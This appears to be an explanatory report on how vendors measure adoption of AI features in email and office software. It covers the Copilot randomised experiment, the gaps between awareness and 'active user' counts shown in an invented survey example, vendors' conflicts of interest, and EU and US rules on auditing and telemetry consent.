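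Smart Compose followed, with inline suggestions. *Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2019) describes the feature's purpose as reducing repetitive typing, and in April 2019 Google announced that it was saving users from typing more than a billion characters a week. Counting characters saved makes sense for phrases like "please find attached", where the writer already knows what to say, but it is a poor measure for suggestions that supply an opinion, because it doesn't distinguish sentences that express the writer's view from sentences that change it.

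Later teams refined the measure. Meta's *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (2023) counts only suggestions that stayed on screen for at least 750 milliseconds, so that programmers had a chance to read them, and reports that they accepted 22%. The database tool had a similar rate, 21%, but its developers warned that acceptance rates "can be gamed easily", because a tool can raise its rate by showing fewer or more trivial suggestions. They proposed another measure:

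*characters accepted per opportunity = characters accepted ÷ editing actions that could have triggered a suggestion*

This is harder to manipulate, but in an email program it would favour whichever assistant wrote most of the message. It also doesn't show what happened to the text afterwards. *The Future of AI-Assisted Writing* (2023), for instance, counts a suggestion as accepted even if the writer later removes it. A vendor could instead measure how much accepted text remains when the user sends the email, although people in a hurry may leave in words they don't much like.

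Accidental use has received less attention. The Brazilian technology site Manual do Usuário suspects that many of Meta AI's billion users reached it by tapping a button in WhatsApp by mistake. The site offers no data, but the suspicion is reasonable, given that Notion users could open an AI assistant just by pressing the space bar.

### Microsoft's Copilot experiment

The best study of AI built into office software is Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues' *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025). Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms recruited 7,137 employees and gave a random half of them access to Copilot in Outlook, Teams, Word and other programs. The researchers followed both groups for up to 24 weeks, using telemetry that Microsoft's products already collected. They could see when people opened emails or edited documents, but not the contents.

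More than 90% of the people with access used Copilot at least once. Weekly use peaked at 55% when they first got it and settled at around 37% in the last two months. Only 1.6% used it every week. A vendor could therefore report that more than 90% of these people were users, or only around 37%, depending on the period it chose.

Average use ranged from 6.3% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another. An employee's firm predicted their use much better than their work habits before the experiment did. Dillon and colleagues couldn't observe why, but mention training and management as possible reasons. If they are right, high usage at a firm may reflect what managers encouraged more than what employees wanted.

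People with access spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, compared with an average of 11.7 hours before the experiment. For those who used Copilot in at least half the weeks, the estimated saving was 3.6 hours, or 31%. The researchers obtained the larger figure by attributing the whole effect to regular users:

*saving per regular user = average saving from access ÷ increase in the share of regular users*

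The two savings imply that access raised the share of regular users by about 36 percentage points (1.29 ÷ 3.56). But the 3.6-hour figure rests on the assumption that less frequent users saved nothing, and it is too high if they saved some time. The 1.3-hour average doesn't depend on this assumption, so it is safer to quote. It also changed less between versions of the study. In an earlier version with 6,000 workers, Dillon and colleagues reported an average saving of 1.4 hours, and 3 hours for "workers who used the tool".

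People with access to Copilot replied to about as many email threads as before, but opened roughly seven fewer emails a week. Dillon and colleagues find this unsurprising if Copilot was summarising threads for them. The researchers estimated email time from when people opened messages, so someone who read a summary instead might have spent longer on email than the telemetry suggests. The telemetry also can't show whether a summary left out something important.

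The effects on documents were less clear. Regular Copilot users finished documents they wrote with colleagues about 25% sooner, but the time they took to finish documents they wrote alone didn't clearly change. Time spent in Word, the number of documents completed and time in meetings didn't clearly change either.

The experiment is good evidence that access to Copilot changed how people handled email. It is weak evidence about features that users never asked for, because the participants had joined a study and many had received training. The firms had also volunteered, and may have picked employees likely to be enthusiastic. The researchers didn't measure the quality of the emails or how they affected recipients.

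### What newer studies add

ActivTrak, which sells software for monitoring employees' work, found the opposite for email. It compared 10,584 people's activity in the 180 days before and after they started using AI, and time spent on email rose by 104%, according to Fortune (2026). The study is more recent than Microsoft's, but people chose when to start using AI and may have done so because their workload was growing. Microsoft used random assignment, so its result is a more convincing estimate of AI's effect, at least for the Copilot of 2023 and 2024.

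Other recent studies are larger but measure different things. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified about 5.5 million sessions with Microsoft's Copilot Chat. In February 2026, looking for information and refining text together made up almost 60% of prompts. The data exclude AI that people use directly in a document or mailbox, such as Outlook's thread summaries. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) tracks messages, active users and the amount of text generated at organisations that bought ChatGPT Enterprise. Those organisations chose a separate product, so their usage doesn't show how people respond to AI that appears in their existing software.

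Surveys have a different weakness, which is that they miss AI use that respondents don't notice. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in the European survey it uses, which asked workers whether they use AI. A person who reads automatic summaries without realising that AI wrote them would answer "no", while the vendor's logs might count the same person as an active user. Comparing the survey answer with the log entry would reveal the mistake, which neither can do alone.

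Young (2026), in *Adoption Telemetry*, criticises dashboards for treating someone who tries an assistant twice a week the same as someone whose work depends on it. He cites ActivTrak data in which 82% of AI users kept using it from one quarter to the next, but only about 2% had made it a consistent part of their work. Young proposes sorting groups of employees into five stages, from noticing AI to embedding it in their work. He tested the thresholds only on simulated data and states that nobody has validated them.

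His system would help a company see whether AI has changed how people work, but it infers even the first stage, noticing, from logged behaviour. An employee who notices a feature and decides to ignore it may leave no trace in the logs, and could look like someone who needs more encouragement.

### A test that asks people

A vendor can learn more by combining telemetry with random assignment and questions. In the following example, all the numbers are invented.

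An email company recruits 4,000 people for a study of its software without telling them which feature it is testing. It randomly assigns 1,000 people to each of four versions. Thread summaries are either on or off by default, and people learn about them from either a line in the release notes or a clear message when they open their first long thread. Agreeing to a vaguely described study isn't specific consent, so the company needs another legal ground to run the versions with summaries on by default.

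After six weeks, the dashboard looks excellent for the 1,000 people whose summaries were on by default and announced only in the release note. In the previous 28 days, 600 of them had a summary appear on their screen, so the company can report 60% "active users". Only 20 have turned the feature off, so it can also report 98% retention.

**The company then surveys awareness.** It first asks what the mail program does automatically, then shows a list of features that includes one that doesn't exist. Thirty-seven per cent recognise the summaries, but 10% also claim to recognise the invented feature, so some people are guessing. If people who don't know about the summaries guess at the same rate, the company can correct for it:

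*share who know = (share recognising the real feature − share recognising the invented one) ÷ (1 − share recognising the invented one)*

This gives (0.37 − 0.10) ÷ 0.90, or 30%. Half as many people know about the feature as the dashboard counts as using it.

**Next, the company asks people to turn the summaries off.** This task has to come after the awareness survey because it reveals that the feature exists. Within three minutes, 310 of the 1,000 succeed, and 90 of those also turn off something they wanted to keep. Since fewer than a third can find the switch when told to look for it, the 98% retention rate is weak evidence that people approve of the summaries. The company restores everyone's settings afterwards.

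The survey asks what people want only after that. It explains what the feature reads and what happens to the data, then offers three answers: on, off or no preference. The software applies each person's answer, so the choice is real. In this group, 22% choose on, 43% choose off and 35% have no preference. With 1,000 people, the margin of error for the 22% is about three percentage points.

| Starting state and notice | Feature on after six weeks | Knew about it | Wanted it when asked |
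|---|---|---|---|
| On, release note | 98% | 30% | 22% |
| On, clear message | 81% | 68% | 24% |
| Off, release note | 4% | 9% | 21% |
| Off, clear message | 19% | 64% | 23% |

The share of people with summaries turned on ranges from 4% to 98%, while the share who want them hardly varies. The differences in the last column are small enough to be chance. Switching rates alone would have left a very wide range of possible values for the share who want summaries, as in the earlier calculation. Here, turning summaries off by default and showing a clear message comes closest to giving people what they choose. Real results could favour turning them on by default, for example if 80% of people wanted the feature once they understood it.

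The company should also check for accidental activation. It can count how often people open an AI feature and close it within two or three seconds, but some of them may have meant to open it and disliked what they saw. Asking a small random sample of these people "Did you mean to open this?" would show how many opened it by accident.

Finally, the company asks everyone again some weeks after their choice. Suppose 40 of the 220 people who wanted summaries now regret it, while 25 of the 430 who refused would like to try them. The number who want the feature falls to 205. The number could also rise, since people sometimes need time to find a use for a tool. In *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2026), scientific staff were reserved about Copilot at first but later rated it more highly, especially for productivity.

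People who know they are in a study probably pay more attention to their software than usual, so real awareness could be lower than the test suggests. A small company could skip the four versions and survey a few hundred existing users instead. It would learn whether its "active users" had heard of the feature, but not how the default or the notice affected them.

### When the vendor holds the data

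The vendor usually chooses which figures to publish, and different figures can make the same product look like a success or a failure. Counts and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, write that millions of people in more than a million companies use Copilot every week. *Microsoft pushed Copilot everywhere, but barely anyone bought it* (Vivek, 2026) reports that fewer than 4.5% of commercial Microsoft 365 customers pay for it. Both can be true, because Microsoft has so many customers and some use a free version.

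Investors also rely on vendors' claims about adoption. In *Shareholders say Microsoft's AI story doesn't match reality as Azure's growth plateaus*, Okemwa (2026) reported in June on a lawsuit accusing Microsoft of misleading investors with overly optimistic statements about Copilot. These are allegations, but they show why a vendor's adoption figures need the same scrutiny as its other commercial claims.

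The conflict of interest also affects the reports customers see. In its usage report, Google encourages administrators to identify people with low adoption "who might benefit from training" and offers to upgrade those who reach their limits. The report doesn't mention that someone might have considered Gemini and decided against it.

Microsoft's marketing team recruited the firms for the Copilot experiment, and three of its four authors worked at Microsoft. That doesn't make the results wrong, and the study reports no clear benefit for meetings, where people used Copilot most, though the marketing team would probably have wanted one. But outsiders can't repeat the analysis without Microsoft's data, and a vendor has little reason to run a study that might show its users don't want a feature.

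Regulators already have some powers to investigate. Under the GDPR, data protection authorities can order a company to provide information and can audit it. An employer that controls the data in its staff's mailboxes has a right to audit the vendor that processes it. In the United States, the FTC can order companies to report on their practices without first accusing them of breaking the law. The EU's Digital Services Act requires independent audits and gives approved researchers access to data, but only for the largest platforms and search engines, so it could help researchers study AI Overviews but not summaries in Gmail.

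These powers don't amount to a duty to measure awareness. A regulator or auditor that wanted useful evidence could ask the vendor for:

- the exact definition of an active user, with automatic displays counted separately from actions people started
- the number of people who had the feature, and how many turned it on or off under each default
- a record of every change to these definitions, with figures under both the old and new versions
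- the results of awareness surveys and off-switch tests, including unfavourable ones
- access for an independent analyst to check the calculations

The vendor should write down its test and main measures before it starts, so it can't pick the most flattering result afterwards. An auditor could also recruit users independently and run the survey and off-switch test without the vendor's logs. This would be cheaper than a full audit and still answer the most important questions.

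All of these figures can be reported without identifying individual employees. Counts and colleagues published only totals that covered at least five users from five customers. Young argues that scoring individuals would turn the measurement into surveillance. Microsoft hides names in its usage reports by default, though administrators can reveal them. Google's user-level report sorts people by high, medium, low or zero usage, which could put pressure on anyone who prefers to write their own emails.

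### Consent to the measurement itself

In the EU, a vendor may need consent for telemetry even if it has a legal ground for running the feature. The ePrivacy Directive requires consent for software to read information from a person's computer or phone, including records of what they clicked. Its exception for what is strictly necessary could cover a crash report that the service needs to keep working, but it is much harder to apply to measuring whether people like a new AI button. Logs created on the vendor's own servers may fall outside this rule, but the GDPR still applies to them.

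Vendors' labels don't settle the legal question, because data required for a usage report may not be necessary to summarise an email. Microsoft now classes the data behind its Copilot usage report as "required service data", so customers don't have to turn on optional diagnostics. In an older version of the report, Microsoft told organisations they had to enable optional telemetry to get comprehensive figures.

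In December 2024, SURF, the IT cooperative for Dutch education and research, advised its members not to use Microsoft 365 Copilot for the time being, partly because it was unclear what personal data Microsoft collected about their use. SURF softened its advice in 2025 after Microsoft made changes.

Measurement can itself be a default-on feature. In November 2026, KBY Technologies' *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Use Case Classification On by Default* reported that Microsoft was starting to categorise the work people do with one of its AI agents, unless customers in its early-access programme turned this off. A category such as "drafting a complaint" could reveal much more than a click count, so this analysis needs its own notice and switch.

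When a vendor asks permission to collect telemetry, people who refuse are missing from the data. They may also be more likely to dislike AI, so the remaining data could overstate how popular a feature is. Collecting their data anyway would be wrong, but the vendor can invite a random sample of all users, including those who refused telemetry, to take a voluntary survey, and report how many declined to answer.
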